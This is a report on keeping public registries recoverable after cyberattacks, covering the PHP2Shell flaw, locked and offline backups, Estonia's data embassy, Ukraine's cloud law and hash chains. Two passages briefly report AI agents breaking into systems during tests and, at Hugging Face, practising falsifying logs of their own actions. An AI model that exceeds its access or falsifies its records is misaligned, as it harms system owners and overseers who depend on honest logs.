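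If several teams of defenders could find the same flaws within months, attackers probably could too. On 17 October, four days before the planned release, Amazon detected an attempt to exploit them on one of its decoy servers. Amazon did not know whether the attacker had found the flaws independently or stolen the details.

Information about the flaws leaked before the release. An anonymous forum user posted some of it on 20 October. The PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, also said that Calif had mistakenly published a revealing video and that another company, Chainguard, had released the repair early, which let attackers study it before most users could install it. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (Poireault, 2026) quotes the head of the internet company Cloudflare as saying that its systems saw thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws in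 the ten hours before the release, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and eventually millions.

The damage was much smaller than one would expect from these numbers. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) counted 209,276 attempts against the company's own sensors by 28 October, but only two succeeded, both from one attacker. The most serious case reported that week was targeted. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reports that China-linked hackers compromised 24 firewalls and that the campaign led to a breach at a network linked to the US government. Counting every automated probe as a serious attempt in the model would therefore greatly exaggerate the risk.

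Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, writes that a wave of mass break-ins did not follow because the flaws were hard to exploit and the largest web hosts had received the fix in advance. He thinks the secrecy "largely held", which is generous given the leaks, but Calif's report came ten weeks before the leaks and gave the big hosts time to prepare. He also thinks the world got lucky and may not be as lucky next time.

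In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the alarm had been an overreaction. It was reasonable for a registry to close its website for a day, because on the morning of 21 October attackers already had some details of the flaws, the fix was not yet available, and nobody could be sure how hard the flaws would be to exploit.

### Shared software, contractors and clouds

The precautions alone took many Dutch services offline at once. *Government websites taken offline over hacking vulnerabilities* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that these included DigiD, the login for government services, and MijnOverheid, a portal where people can see their personal data. MijnOverheid was back that evening, but DigiD was still unreachable, according to *Diverse websites weer online na beveiligingslek in PHP* (Dagblad010, 2026). An outage of a shared login can therefore cut off public access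 to a register even when the register itself is undamaged.

A single contractor can interrupt a service that many public bodies use. The company NotuBiz switched off a platform on which more than 100 Dutch municipalities, provinces and water boards publish official documents, although it had no sign of a break-in, according to Hart van Nederland's *Digitale systemen van overheden en hoger onderwijs uit voorzorg offline* (2026). An intruder who controlled such a company might be able to do the same.

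Shared systems can make many registries fail at once, even if the average number of outages stays the same. If the 200 invented registries fail independently, with five outages a year, a country's recovery specialists can usually deal with them one at a time. But if ten cloud providers each host 20 registries, and a successful attack on a provider shuts down all 20, the same average means 20 simultaneous outages about every four years. All 20 registries then need the same specialists and new equipment in the same week. If the provider also controls their backups, an attacker with one stolen account might destroy all of those too.

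Sharing a provider also has a large advantage, because a competent provider can repair a flaw for all its customers at once. Early repairs at a few big hosts protected a large part of the web from PHP2Shell. A small registry that moves to a well-run cloud may therefore have fewer outages, but the country's worst possible outage becomes larger. Keeping one copy of each register with a different provider, under different administrators, would preserve much of the advantage at a modest cost.

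### Reasons to expect less destruction

Few people who could destroy a registry want to. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) says AI is unlikely to fundamentally change attackers' goals but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. A state that leaves its neighbour's land register alone because it fears retaliation will still fear it when the attack becomes easier. If most of the attackers added by automation want only to copy data, thefts could rise tenfold while the number of outages hardly changes.

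This is a good reply about states but a weaker one about criminals, who may delete servers even when they want money, as apparently happened in Romania. Cheap agents could also let people act on grudges they never had the skill to act on before, such as someone who has lost an inheritance case. And agents can break into systems without anyone intending it, as OpenAI's did during tests, although none of those known cases involved destruction.

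Defenders can use the same tools. Horne pointed out that the developers of Linux, the operating system on many servers, had repaired more than a thousand flaws in one month. Defenders have an advantage because one repair protects everyone who installs it, while an attacker has to break into each victim separately. But old systems may get no repair. The PHP updates covered only versions 8.2 and later, and Greig cites an estimate by the security company Cisco Talos that about half of the vulnerable systems may never receive an update.

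A published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. In 2025 the British government reported that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation had already shrunk to days, and expected AI to shorten it further, according to digit.fyi. AI-assisted defence therefore mainly benefits organisations that can install updates quickly. That year the NCSC forecast a divide between systems that keep pace and a large proportion that become more vulnerable. Many registries have old applications and small IT departments, so they are likely to be among the more vulnerable.

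Most attacks still use methods that defenders know how to stop. Horne said the danger arose because attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a much larger scale, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* (Woollacott, 2026) likewise reports that organisations still need to improve their basic security. The controls that were missing in Romania would have obstructed an AI agent as well as a person.

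Basic controls help even against flaws that have no fix yet. No update could have protected a website from the attempt on 17 October, but network segmentation would have limited how far an intruder could move beyond the web server.

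## Backups that an intruder cannot reach

An intruder who gets past a registry's other defences may gain administrator control over everything on the registry's network. The registry can then recover only from a copy of its data outside the intruder's control. It can keep a copy on storage that blocks deletion, disconnect the copy from the network, or give it to a separate organisation, perhaps in another country.

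### Copies that nobody can delete

An immutable backup is a copy that nobody, administrators included, can change or delete before a set date. The oldest kind uses write-once tapes or optical discs, which the drive will not overwrite. An intruder on the network cannot get around this protection, but the copy can still be lost to fire or theft in the store room.

Newer backup systems often use ordinary disks with a storage lock. An administrator sets a period, say 90 days, and until it ends the storage system rejects every request to delete or overwrite the copy. Staff can restore from a locked copy at once because it stays online. But the lock is enforced by the storage system, so an intruder who controls the physical server underneath may be able to bypass it and erase the disks.

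Cloud providers commonly offer two strengths of lock. The weaker lock lets an administrator with a special permission shorten the retention period or remove the lock. It prevents accidents but fails if an intruder has stolen that administrator's account. The stricter lock can't be removed early by any customer account. Some customers avoid it because a typing error can make them pay for ten years of storage instead of one.

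Storage described as "immutable" can still allow deletion. *Ransomware Risk Management* (Souppaya, Barker and colleagues, 2026), NIST's current guidance, advises organisations to store data in an immutable format, which it explains as a database that does not automatically overwrite older data. That describes versioning, which keeps old versions but may let an administrator delete them. Hive Security, an anonymous blog, also warns against confusing versioning with immutability, and suggests trying to delete a protected copy with an administrator's account. A registry can easily run this test on a dummy copy.

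Even a strict lock depends on a clock, because it expires on a set date. If the storage system takes the time from a server that the intruder controls, the intruder may be able to move the clock past the expiry date and then delete everything. The storage system should therefore keep its own time or refuse large jumps in the time it receives.

Encryption keys and customer accounts are also weak points, according to the NCSC's *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups* (November 2024). Losing the key means losing the backup, so the NCSC suggests printing a master key on paper and keeping it in a safe. An intruder could also close the customer's cloud account or delete every login to it. The customer should therefore agree with the provider on another way to restore access, such as a passphrase that the customer keeps on paper and confirms by telephone.

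If a backup system keeps a fixed number of copies, such as the latest 30, an intruder can also replace all the good ones by making 30 corrupted ones in an afternoon. The NCSC advises keeping copies for a fixed time instead.

Where a full lock is impractical, the NCSC accepts other barriers. One is soft deletion, in which the system hides a deleted copy but keeps it recoverable for a set period. If that period is 14 days and an intruder deletes the backups on 1 August, staff have until 15 August to notice before the copies are permanently lost. Another barrier is to make the provider confirm every unusual deletion through a separate channel, which an intruder would also have to break into. Both work only if someone at the registry is paying attention, and the alerts need to reach staff even when the registry's own email is down.

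### Copies without a connection

An offline backup has no network connection to the system it protects, so an intruder cannot send it a command. Staff usually write the copy to tape, take the tape out and store it in another building. A tape left in a robotic library is not offline, because whoever controls the robot can load the tape and erase it.

communitiesuk, a site with British guidance for local councils, advises connecting a backup only when necessary and never connecting all the backups at once. With two removable disks, for example, staff can always leave one on the shelf while the other is copying. An intruder who strikes during the copying then destroys only one of them.

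A vault is a separate storage system that automatically connects to the registry to copy data, perhaps for two hours a night, and then disconnects. It is reachable only 8% of the time, but an intruder can wait for the next connection. One who stays for 14 days gets 14 connections, or 28 hours in total. Having the vault collect the data itself and accept no commands from the registry's network gives better protection than limiting connection time. An intruder can then feed it bad data but cannot delete the older copies.

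Offline copies are usually older than online ones. A registry that takes 5,000 entries a day and writes a tape every week could lose up to 35,000 entries if only the tape survived. With a locked copy every hour, it could lose about 200. Keeping both is useful because the locked copies preserve recent work and the tape is a fallback if someone finds a way around the lock.

### The 3-2-1 rule and its extensions

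The best-known backup rule, 3-2-1, is to keep three copies on two types of storage media, with one copy at another site. CISA still recommends it to businesses, and separately advises them to encrypt their backups, keep offline copies and practise restoring them.

Organisations count the three copies in the 3-2-1 rule differently. Truesec, a security company, includes the working data, so an attack that destroys it leaves two copies. *Backups & DRP in the ransomware era* (2025), from the security company NVISO, calls for three copies of the backup itself. A registry that buys a "3-2-1" service should ask whether the supplier counts the working data as one of the three.

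The rule works well against fires and broken disks but leaves a large gap against intruders, because a registry can follow it while keeping all three copies online under one password. James L, a researcher at the NCSC, described incidents in which ransomware had reached connected drives and cloud copies, and therefore added a rule that one copy must be offline (*Offline backups in an online world*, 2019).

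A later version of the 3-2-1 backup rule, 3-2-1-1-0, also requires one immutable or offline copy and zero errors in a test restoration. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce presents it as protection against double extortion, although it does not address the threat to publish stolen data.

Souppaya and colleagues ask for a copy that is offline or otherwise out of the attacker's reach, regular tests of restoration, and a check of each backup's integrity before staff use it. The number of copies is not central to their advice, and the NCSC's cloud principles do not set a number either. These requirements are a better starting point for a registry than a number of copies, because three copies that can all fail together protect it little better than one.

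### What a shared password does to three copies

If each of three copies has a 10% chance of being lost in an attack, and the losses are independent, the chance of losing all three is 10% × 10% × 10% = 0.1%, or one in a thousand.

Now suppose that one password opens all three, and that there is a 5% chance that an intruder steals it and deletes everything. In the other 95% of cases the copies are independent as before:

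chance of losing everything = 5% + 95% × 0.1% ≈ 5.1%

The shared password makes a total loss about fifty times as likely. Buying more copies barely helps.

| Arrangement | Chance of losing every copy |
|---|---|
| Three independent copies | 0.1% |
| Three copies under one password | 5.1% |
| Six copies under one password | 5.0% |
| Three copies, one of them beyond the password's reach | 0.6% |

In the last arrangement, an intruder with the password destroys two copies, and the third has a 10% chance of being lost. The total chance of losing all three is 5% × 10% + 95% × 0.1%, or about 0.6%. Moving one existing copy to a separate account therefore reduces the risk far more than buying three new ones. NVISO recommends keeping backups under separate accounts and in a separate part of the network.

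Backup copies can share the same backup software, cloud provider or trusted administrator, as well as a password. A registry could list everything its copies have in common and ask what would happen if an intruder controlled each item.

The 5% is an invented figure, and the real one may be much higher once an intruder is inside. In the Sophos survey of ransomware victims, attackers tried to compromise the backups of 94% of victims, with a success rate of 57%. If that rate refers to the attempts on backups, attackers compromised the backups of about 54% of all the victims (94% × 57%).

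Sophos has a commercial interest in a high figure, and its survey leaves out organisations that stopped an intruder early. The 54% is therefore too high as a forecast for an average break-in, but it is a fair warning about attacks in which data is encrypted. The totals also combine ordinary online backups with locked and offline ones, so they don't measure how much locking backups or keeping them offline helps.

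There is even less evidence on restoration. The 63% success rate among organisations that paid a ransom measures how often the criminals' decryption keys worked, not how often the victims' backups did. An unusually complete public count comes from the Daejeon fire. Recovery took three months, even though almost every burned system had a backup and no intruder was trying to destroy the copies.

### How long to keep the copies

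A registry needs at least one copy from before the intruder arrived, so it must keep copies for longer than the intruder stays undetected. The NCSC gives the example of keeping daily copies for a month and monthly copies for a year.

| Case | Time inside before the destruction | Clean copy among 30 daily ones? | Clean copy among 12 monthly ones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romania's land registry, 2026 | 3 days | Yes | Yes |
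| Ireland's health service, 2021 | 57 days | No | Yes |
| Albania's government, 2022 | 14 months | No | No |

To survive an attack like the one on Albania, a registry needs a few backup copies that are more than a year old. Keeping one copy a year for three years would add only three copies to the schedule.

Old copies are safer but less complete. In a case like Ireland's, the newest monthly copy from before the break-in could be up to 88 days old, because the intrusion lasted 57 days and the copy could have been made up to 31 days before it began. At 5,000 entries a day, that puts up to 440,000 later entries in doubt. The registry could load these entries from a newer copy and check them against the old one and the deeds, which is slow but much better than having nothing to compare them with.

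Mistakes are another reason to keep old copies. *All about good backups*, from the Dutch cybersecurity agency NCSC-NL, points out that staff may take months to notice that a colleague has deleted a file by accident. A forged land title can stay hidden even longer, perhaps until the owner tries to sell.

A backup must stay locked for as long as the registry needs to keep it. If a registry keeps copies for a year but locks them for only two weeks, an intruder who has been inside for a month can delete every copy made before the break-in and leave only the later, suspect ones.

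### How long a restoration takes

Copying 100 terabytes back over a connection of 10 gigabits a second takes at least 22 hours. The calculation starts by turning terabytes into bits:

100 terabytes × 8 bits per byte = 800,000 gigabits
800,000 gigabits ÷ 10 gigabits a second = 80,000 seconds ≈ 22 hours

This assumes that the connection runs at full speed throughout and that the disks at both ends can keep up. At half that speed, it takes 44 hours. Over a connection of 1 gigabit a second, it takes more than nine days, so a registry with a copy abroad might do better to send the disks by plane. Checking the data by reading it all again could take another 22 hours.

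A registry can avoid some of this wait because it rarely needs everything at once. Suppose the entries take up 2 terabytes and scanned deeds the other 98. The entries then take 27 minutes to copy, and registrars can start checking them while the scans are copied. This works only if the registry stores the two separately and has decided in advance which to copy first.

A registry that aims to reopen within two days of an attack should measure its restoration speed in advance, because it cannot expect to buy a faster connection and have it working within hours.

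### Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg

Some states want copies that would survive the loss of their own territory. Estonia, which has 1.3 million people and a 294-kilometre border with Russia, keeps such copies in Luxembourg, in what it calls a data embassy. Estonia owns the servers, and a treaty protects them much as it would an embassy. They are in a data centre that belongs to Luxembourg's government, according to OECD OPSI, a collection of public administration case studies.

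Estonia and Luxembourg signed the treaty on 20 June 2017. Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant approbation du Agreement between the Grand Duchy* (2017), the bill that put it before Luxembourg's parliament, contains the full text. Luxembourg's officials may enter the premises only with Estonia's approval, which the treaty presumes in a fire or similar emergency. Luxembourg's authorities may not search or seize the data, which the treaty treats as Estonian state archives, and Estonia's equipment is immune from legal process. Luxembourg must guard the premises as well as it guards its own.

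Under the treaty, Luxembourg leases the premises to Estonia, and Luxembourg's laws apply where international and EU law leave a gap. This gives Estonia less authority over the site than Siim Sikkut, then the Estonian government's chief information officer, suggested when he said "it's our territory, our jurisdiction" (Euronews, 2019). Luxembourg's government also told its parliament that the centre is not legally an embassy, that the Vienna Convention on diplomatic relations does not apply, and that nobody working there gets immunity.

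Estonia negotiated a treaty rather than try to rely on the Vienna Convention. According to Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data*, it did not want to be the first state to test in court whether the convention covers servers. Microsoft has a commercial interest here because it sells cloud services to governments, but Estonia's caution was sensible, since diplomats wrote the convention in 1961 with paper archives in mind.

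Either country can end the treaty with 24 months' notice, which should be enough time to move the data elsewhere in peacetime. If the treaty ends and nobody can identify Estonia's authorised representative, Luxembourg must protect the archives as it protects its own and hand them over only to a legal representative of Estonia. During an occupation, Luxembourg might therefore have to decide which of two governments legally represents Estonia, and the treaty contains no test for deciding this.

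Accounts of what the embassy holds differ. e-Estonia (2020), the state's promotional office, wrote of ten strategic datasets. Cerulus and O’Regan (2026), in *L’Estonia ha un piano digitale per difendersi dalla Russia*, describe what is effectively a copy of all official documents, from the civil and land registers to the legal codes. Estonia may have added datasets since 2020, or the journalists may have described the contents imprecisely. Both accounts are consistent with the embassy holding the main registers.

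It is also unclear how much the embassy can do besides store data. e-Estonia says it can run the most critical services, but officials told Cerulus and O'Regan in November 2026 that Estonia was still moving from preserving data to running services. Tõnu Grünberg, one of the planners, said that all fundamental services should stay fully operational whatever happens, and that Estonia was moving systems to Luxembourg and other sites in Europe. The embassy can probably run some services today, but Estonia cannot yet govern from there.

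Running a service abroad is much harder than storing a copy. The application, the login system and the connections between registers must all work there, and someone has to keep them updated. Estonians would also need a way to prove who they are. A stored copy needs only space, power and a key. For a registry whose main concern is a wiper, storing a copy is more urgent than being able to run the service abroad.

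A few other states have followed. Monaco opened its own data embassy in Luxembourg in July 2021, according to the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*. Cerulus and O'Regan also reported that on 12 November 2026 Britain and Norway announced the possible creation of digital embassies. But the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) only records an agreement to explore commercial hosting of public computing work. It creates no legal obligations and does not mention embassies.

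### Ukraine's move to foreign clouds

Ukraine had no time to negotiate a treaty, so on 12 March 2022, less than three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion, its government allowed state bodies to move their systems to clouds abroad. Parliament passed a law to the same effect three days later. The registers that could be copied abroad include the land cadastre, the register of property rights and the population register, according to Transparency International Ukraine's *Backup copies of public registers are allowed to be located abroad*.

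During martial law and for six months afterwards, Law 2130-IX allows state bodies to run the registers themselves, not just store backups, on foreign servers. They must also make encrypted copies on separate physical media, which they may send to Ukrainian embassies. Copies stored in an embassy are offline, abroad and under diplomatic protection. The law bars storage in occupied territory, in aggressor or sanctioned states, and in countries that belong to a customs or military union with them.

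Parliament passed the law in March, but it took effect only on 1 July, the day after the official gazette printed it. The government's decision of 12 March therefore had to serve as the legal basis during the most dangerous months. A state that waits for an invasion before changing its law may get the change too late, even if parliament acts quickly.

Resolution 1500 established the detailed rules in December 2022. An agency must get approval from the security service, which has ten working days to reply. It may not send state secrets abroad, and it must encrypt confidential data in the backups. Only the Ukrainian side may hold the keys. The contract must set out how the provider will report incidents, return the data and delete its own copies.

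The rules let each agency decide how often to make a backup. That flexibility makes sense for a register that hardly changes, but it is a weakness for a land register, because an agency could comply with a copy that is months old.

The law originally treated the move as temporary. As amended in 2023, it requires agencies to bring their systems, copies and registers back to Ukraine within six months of the end of martial law. But in early 2025, dev.ua's *The government supported a resolution on regulating cloud services* reported that a government resolution would let state registers stay in foreign data centres after the war. A resolution cannot override a law, so the registers can stay abroad only if parliament changes the duty to return them or Ukraine's separate law on cloud services provides an exception.

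Keeping copies abroad after the war seems wise, since Russian missiles and hackers would still be able to reach Kyiv. Distance helps protect the copies from bombs, floods and fires, but hackers may still reach them. The group that attacked the Justice Ministry's registers in 2024 claimed to have destroyed backups in Poland, though the ministry still recovered. If one administrator's account can delete files in both Kyiv and Warsaw, an intruder who takes it over can destroy both copies, so it helps to use separate accounts for each site.

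Agencies can store backups with a separate organisation without sending them abroad. Under a 2025 draft of Resolution 311, Ukrainian agencies would deposit backup copies with a national backup centre. An intruder who controlled one agency would then also have to break into the centre. The drawback is that the centre would hold copies from many agencies, so its administrators would need at least as much protection as those agencies.

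### Legal control, dependence and privacy

A treaty like Estonia's gives a state the firmest legal control, because the host country has promised not to enter or search the site. Under an ordinary cloud contract, a court in the provider's home country or in the country where the servers are located might order the provider to hand over data. Encryption limits the damage if the state alone holds the key, because the provider can then hand over only unreadable files.

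Encryption protects a register that runs abroad less well than a backup stored there. The register's servers have to decrypt entries to answer a search, so the key or the decrypted data is on the provider's machines while they work. Ukraine's rule on keys covers backups, transfers and administrators' connections, so it suits storage better than live services.

Someone also has to be able to find the decryption key in a crisis. If Estonia kept the only key in Tallinn and lost the city, it could not read the copy in Luxembourg. If it stored the key next to the data, anyone who broke in could read everything. A third location is better, and the state can divide the key so that any two of three officials can rebuild it. No official can then read the data alone, and the state can still recover it if one of them is missing.

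Mando Rachovitsa, a legal scholar at the University of Nottingham, argues that a state can exercise sovereignty over its data outside its territory if it combines international law and technology well. Legal Theory Blog's *Rachovitsa on the Data Embassy Model* (2026) reproduces the abstract, which uses Estonia as its main case. The argument is persuasive for legal control, but practical control is less certain because the state still depends on the host's electricity, cables and goodwill, even if the host promises not to enter the room where the data is stored.

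Storing data with a commercial provider creates a different kind of dependence. Estonia long kept only less critical data, such as information on its roads, with Amazon and Microsoft, and reserved the essential data for Luxembourg, according to DW's *World's first 'data embassy'*. It is now developing secure applications on both companies' clouds and on a state platform. On 12 November 2026 a Microsoft outage hit companies and governments around the world, and Cerulus and O'Regan cited it as a reason for states to spread their services over several suppliers. This is fairly easy for backups, because any provider can store a copy in a standard format, but a live service built on one company's tools is much harder to move.

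Every extra copy also gives thieves another target. A stolen health register does the same harm whether the thief took it from the hospital or from the backup vault, and a data embassy with all of a state's registers in one place would attract spies. Encryption is the main defence here too. A registry can also leave out of its backups any data it would not need after a disaster, such as old search logs.

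### What it costs

Backup storage need not be expensive if the registry avoids copying unchanged data repeatedly. Suppose a register takes up 5 terabytes and 1% of it changes each day. Keeping 90 days of complete daily copies takes 450 terabytes. Making a complete copy once a week and saving only the changes on other days takes about 69 terabytes. At a hypothetical price of €20 per terabyte a month, daily complete copies would cost €9,000 a month and weekly ones with daily changes about €1,400.

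Making a complete copy each week and saving only the changes in between is cheaper, but it carries a small extra risk. To rebuild a registry as it stood on a given day, staff need the last complete copy and every set of changes up to that day. If one set is damaged, they cannot rebuild that day or any later day until the next complete copy, so it is better to make complete copies weekly than yearly.

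A second provider would raise the bill to about €2,800 a month, which is still modest for a national register. Staff are probably the larger expense, because someone has to move the tapes, answer the alerts, manage a second set of accounts and spend a few days a year on test restorations. A small registry may not have anyone to do this, so a shared national service could be the cheapest way to get a copy under separate control.

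### Locked copies and the duty to erase data

A lock that stops an intruder from deleting data also stops the registry from deleting it, which can conflict with European data protection law. The law requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than necessary and gives people a right to have it erased in some cases. An exception covers data that an authority needs for a task in the public interest, so a house owner cannot demand removal from the land register. The conflict arises with other data, such as closed user accounts, health data shared with consent that the patient later withdrew, or an entry that a court has ordered the registry to remove.

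If backups are locked for 90 days, data removed from the register stays in them for up to 90 more days. This is easy to justify, because few people can read the backups and the data disappears on a known date. A ten-year lock on the whole register would be much harder to justify. A registry can give most copies a short lock and keep only a few for longer, leaving out of those any data it has no duty to preserve.

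The danger is greater when a backup is restored, because this can undo recent removals and restrictions. If a registry has hidden the address of a woman who moved to escape a violent former partner, restoring a copy from the week before would make the address visible again. The registry needs a list of all removals and restrictions made since each copy, stored safely outside the main system, and must apply it before anyone can search the restored register. The list can use record numbers instead of names, so that it doesn't become a new collection of sensitive data.

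Some systems satisfy the duty to erase personal data by encrypting each person's data with a separate key. Staff can then erase a person from every copy, including the locked ones, by deleting that person's key. But an intruder who reaches the key store could delete every key and make everyone's locked data unreadable. For a land or civil register, where few people have a right to erasure, the risk is hardly worth taking. It may be acceptable for a health register based on consent, provided that the registry also keeps an offline copy of the keys and removes erased keys from that copy after a short delay.

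## Hash chains and blockchains for registry records

A registry that restores a backup still has to show that nobody altered the copy. It can do this with little computing power by using hashes, provided that someone outside the registry holds them. Blockchains also use hashes, and can spread copies of the records among many computers. Several governments have tried blockchains for land titles since 2015, but most projects ended without a working register.

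### How hashes fix a record

A hash function turns data of any length into a fixed-length fingerprint, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces 32 bytes. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing one letter of an owner's name gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to write a false entry that has the same hash as the true one.

Separate hashes for each entry show whether an entry has changed, but not whether someone has changed the order. A hash chain shows both, because the registry computes each new hash from the new entry and the hash before it:

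new hash = hash of (new entry + previous hash)

Suppose entries 501 and 502 are mortgages on the same house, and an intruder swaps them so that the second bank ranks first. The hash of entry 501 changes, and so does every hash after it.

An intruder who controls the database can alter an entry and recompute all the later hashes within minutes, so a chain kept entirely inside the registry is little proof that the records are intact. The registry has to put the latest hash out of the intruder's reach, for example by printing it in a newspaper every evening. That hash covers every earlier entry, so an intruder who breaks in on Tuesday might alter that day's entries unnoticed, but a change to Monday's entries would no longer match the hash printed on Monday evening.

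Checking one old entry against a chain requires all the data that came after it. A Merkle tree avoids this. The registry hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until one hash, the root, remains. With four entries A, B, C and D, the root combines a joint hash of A and B with a joint hash of C and D. To prove that C belongs to the set, the registry supplies the hash of D and the joint hash of A and B. A bank hashes C, combines it with the hash of D and then with the joint hash of A and B, and checks that the result equals the published root.

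A proof needs one hash for each level of the tree. A tree with 25 levels has room for 2²⁵, or about 33.6 million, entries, and one with 26 levels has room for about 67.1 million. A register with 40 million entries therefore needs 26 levels:

26 hashes × 32 bytes = 832 bytes

That is small enough to print as a square barcode on an extract. A list of all 40 million hashes would take 1.28 gigabytes.

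The proof shows only that the entry was in the register when the registry published that root. Someone who has sold a house still has a valid proof against a root published before the sale. A buyer therefore needs a proof against the latest root, and the tree must have one fixed place for each plot's current owner.

### Catching a silent alteration

Suppose Tomas has owned a house for a year when an intruder edits the database to make an accomplice the owner. That night an outside auditor recomputes the hashes of all earlier entries, and the result does not match the root hash published the evening before. The registry learns of the change within a day, rather than when Tomas tries to sell. If the auditor has kept the whole hash tree, about 2.6 gigabytes, it can follow the mismatch down from the root and find the altered entry in 26 steps. The registry then needs a backup to recover the entry's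 original contents.

The auditor must do this on its own machines, because an intruder with an administrator's account at the registry could make a checking program there falsely report a match.

Konashevych and Poblet (2018), in *Is Blockchain Hashing an Effective Method for Electronic Governance?*, describe how an intruder can get around a hash check by replacing a record and publishing a hash of the false version as if it were correct. To prevent this, the registry can record every change as a new entry that refers to the old one, and require the responsible official's digital signature on each new entry.

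Neither rule stops an intruder who files a false sale through a notary's stolen account, because the entry has a genuine signature and a correct hash. The chain does preserve the date of the false sale and the account used to file it. The registry could also send Tomas a message whenever someone files an entry about his plot.

Published hashes would have helped after recent attacks. Romania's government announced that the integrity of its property database had been confirmed, but did not explain how. An outside expert could have tested that claim against a root hash published the evening before the break-in. In Slovakia, where attackers had reportedly compromised one of four backups, hashes could have shown which copies were genuine.

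Hash chains can protect logs in the same way. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face practised falsifying the record of their own actions. A hash chain would expose log entries that were changed after they were written, but not entries that were false from the start.

### What survives when an intruder wipes the data centre

A hash can't restore a lost record. It is only 32 bytes long, however long the deed is, and no one can compute the text from it. Only a full copy can restore the record, so the important difference between designs is who holds full copies.

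| Design | What others hold | What survives a wiped data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes published outside the registry | A few bytes a day | Only the means to check a backup |
| Ledger run by several state bodies | A full copy each, if the ledger stores whole entries | The entries, but not scanned deeds or the registry's application unless those have copies too |
| Public blockchain with hashes | Hashes on thousands of computers | Only the means to check a backup |
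| Public blockchain with whole entries | Every entry, readable by anyone | The entries |

A distributed ledger is a record copied across several parties who agree on each addition by a fixed procedure. Anyone can join a public blockchain, such as Bitcoin, but an administrator decides who can join a permissioned ledger.

Ukraine's land cadastre combined several of these designs in a pilot project from 2017. According to Konashevych and Poblet, government computers put hashes of cadastre records on a permissioned ledger and periodically put a hash of the ledger on a public blockchain, at first Bitcoin and later Emercoin. The campaign group Transparency International had a computer that could read the ledger but not write to it. The hashes could help someone notice if an intruder replaced data in the cadastre's own database, but they could not prevent the change or restore the original records.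 Transparency International Ukraine therefore overstated the protection when it announced that the technology would make it impossible to replace data through outside interference.

### Estonia and Georgia

Estonia has used hashes for state records longer than any other country. It began working with Guardtime in 2011, according to SiliconANGLE (2016). Guardtime's system, KSI, uses linked time-stamping, which ties the hash of each record to a time and to earlier hashes. KSI is similar to the hash chain described above, although Guardtime calls it a blockchain.

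Accounts differ on where it started. According to a PwC report quoted by ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, it started with the succession register in 2012. Priisalu, in the slides *Implementation of Blockchain technologies in Estonian government*, names official announcements and the register of marital property. He also lists system logs and the logs of X-Road, the network through which Estonian agencies exchange data. According to Guardtime (2019), by 2019 the system covered health records, the property, business and succession registers, the courts' system and the state gazette, among others. The 2016 agreement on health records concerned more than a million of them.

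Guardtime's 2019 presentation assigns confidentiality to Estonia's identity cards, availability to X-Road, and only integrity to KSI. Estonia also keeps full copies in Luxembourg, which it would need after a wiper attack.

Invest in Estonia's *KSI blockchain provides truth over trust* reports that customers can detect unauthorised changes in real time. The claim is plausible because checking a hash takes a fraction of a second, but it comes from a state body that promotes Estonian companies. A list of alterations the system had caught would be better evidence.

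In 2016, Georgia worked with the Bitcoin company Bitfury to add a similar layer to its land register, recording a cryptographic certificate of each agreement and the time of registration on a ledger. U4's *Anti-corruption reforms have been successful in Georgia* (2022), an article from a Norwegian anti-corruption centre, argues that the ledger was credited with the results of earlier reforms. From 2004 onwards, Georgia had replaced its old registries, digitised its maps and simplified registration. In a 2004 survey, 97% of respondents called the civil registry the most corrupt agency in the country, and two years later 97% thought it was free of corruption. Georgia's score on an international corruption index levelled off after 2016.

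This is good evidence that the ledger did not cause the fall in corruption, but it is weak evidence about security, because a corruption index would not reflect a prevented forgery. A more serious criticism is that Georgia chose the ledger without comparing it with other solutions. According to a 2019 study that U4 cites, the project happened largely because Bitfury was already in the country and encouraged the government to try the technology. The study found no evaluation of the project's cost efficiency.

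Georgia's justice ministry signed a memorandum with Hedera, a ledger platform, on 1 December 2025 (Rahimova, 2025, *Georgia signs MoU with Hedera to explore blockchain use in public registry*). A working group is studying how to move registry data onto Hedera's network, according to the National Agency of Public Registry's *A new concept for transferring data to the blockchain network* (2025). The agency's announcement does not mention the earlier Bitfury system, so it is unclear whether Georgia still uses it.

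### Projects that never became registers

The project in Honduras seems never to have started. In May 2015 Reuters reported that the company Factom would put the country's land titles on a blockchain. By December Factom was calling the project "stalled", according to CoinDesk's *Blockchain Land Title Project 'Stalls' in Honduras*, but enthusiasts cited the case for years. Konashevych (2020) draws the lesson in *Constraints and Benefits of the Blockchain Use for Real Estate* that a country with corrupt land records may gain most from such a system but needs the political will to introduce it.

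Sweden's land authority, Lantmäteriet, had a trustworthy registry and ran a serious trial of blockchain. Its head of development told Computer Weekly, in *Sweden trials blockchain for land registry management*, that it wanted to find out whether blockchain was "an actual next-generation technology we could use for registries". The authority worked with the start-up ChromaWay and two banks, and the second phase ended in March 2017 with a working test system.

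Attraverso's *Trust on the Blockchain* (2017) explains that the authority in the trial would continue to decide who owned what, and the ledger would only record its decisions. The project's own report, *The Land Registry in the blockchain* (2017), acknowledged that a thief could still steal a property by starting a sale with stolen or forged identification.

Blockchange, a research project on blockchain and social change, reports that small-scale official use began by July 2017 and that Lantmäteriet, Sweden's land registration authority, was choosing participants for the first real sales in March 2018. Konashevych found that no working system existed at the state level by 2020. Both can be right, since a small trial is not a national register. Konashevych thinks Sweden had little reason to replace a system that worked, and that any transaction on the ledger was pointless while only the central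 register had legal force.

Other projects ended similarly. According to Konashevych, Bitfury planned a system like Georgia's for Ukraine but abandoned it. The company Bitland had promised since 2014 to register land in Ghana but never did. Cook County, Illinois, tested hashed deeds but went no further.

### Newer systems in 2025 and 2026

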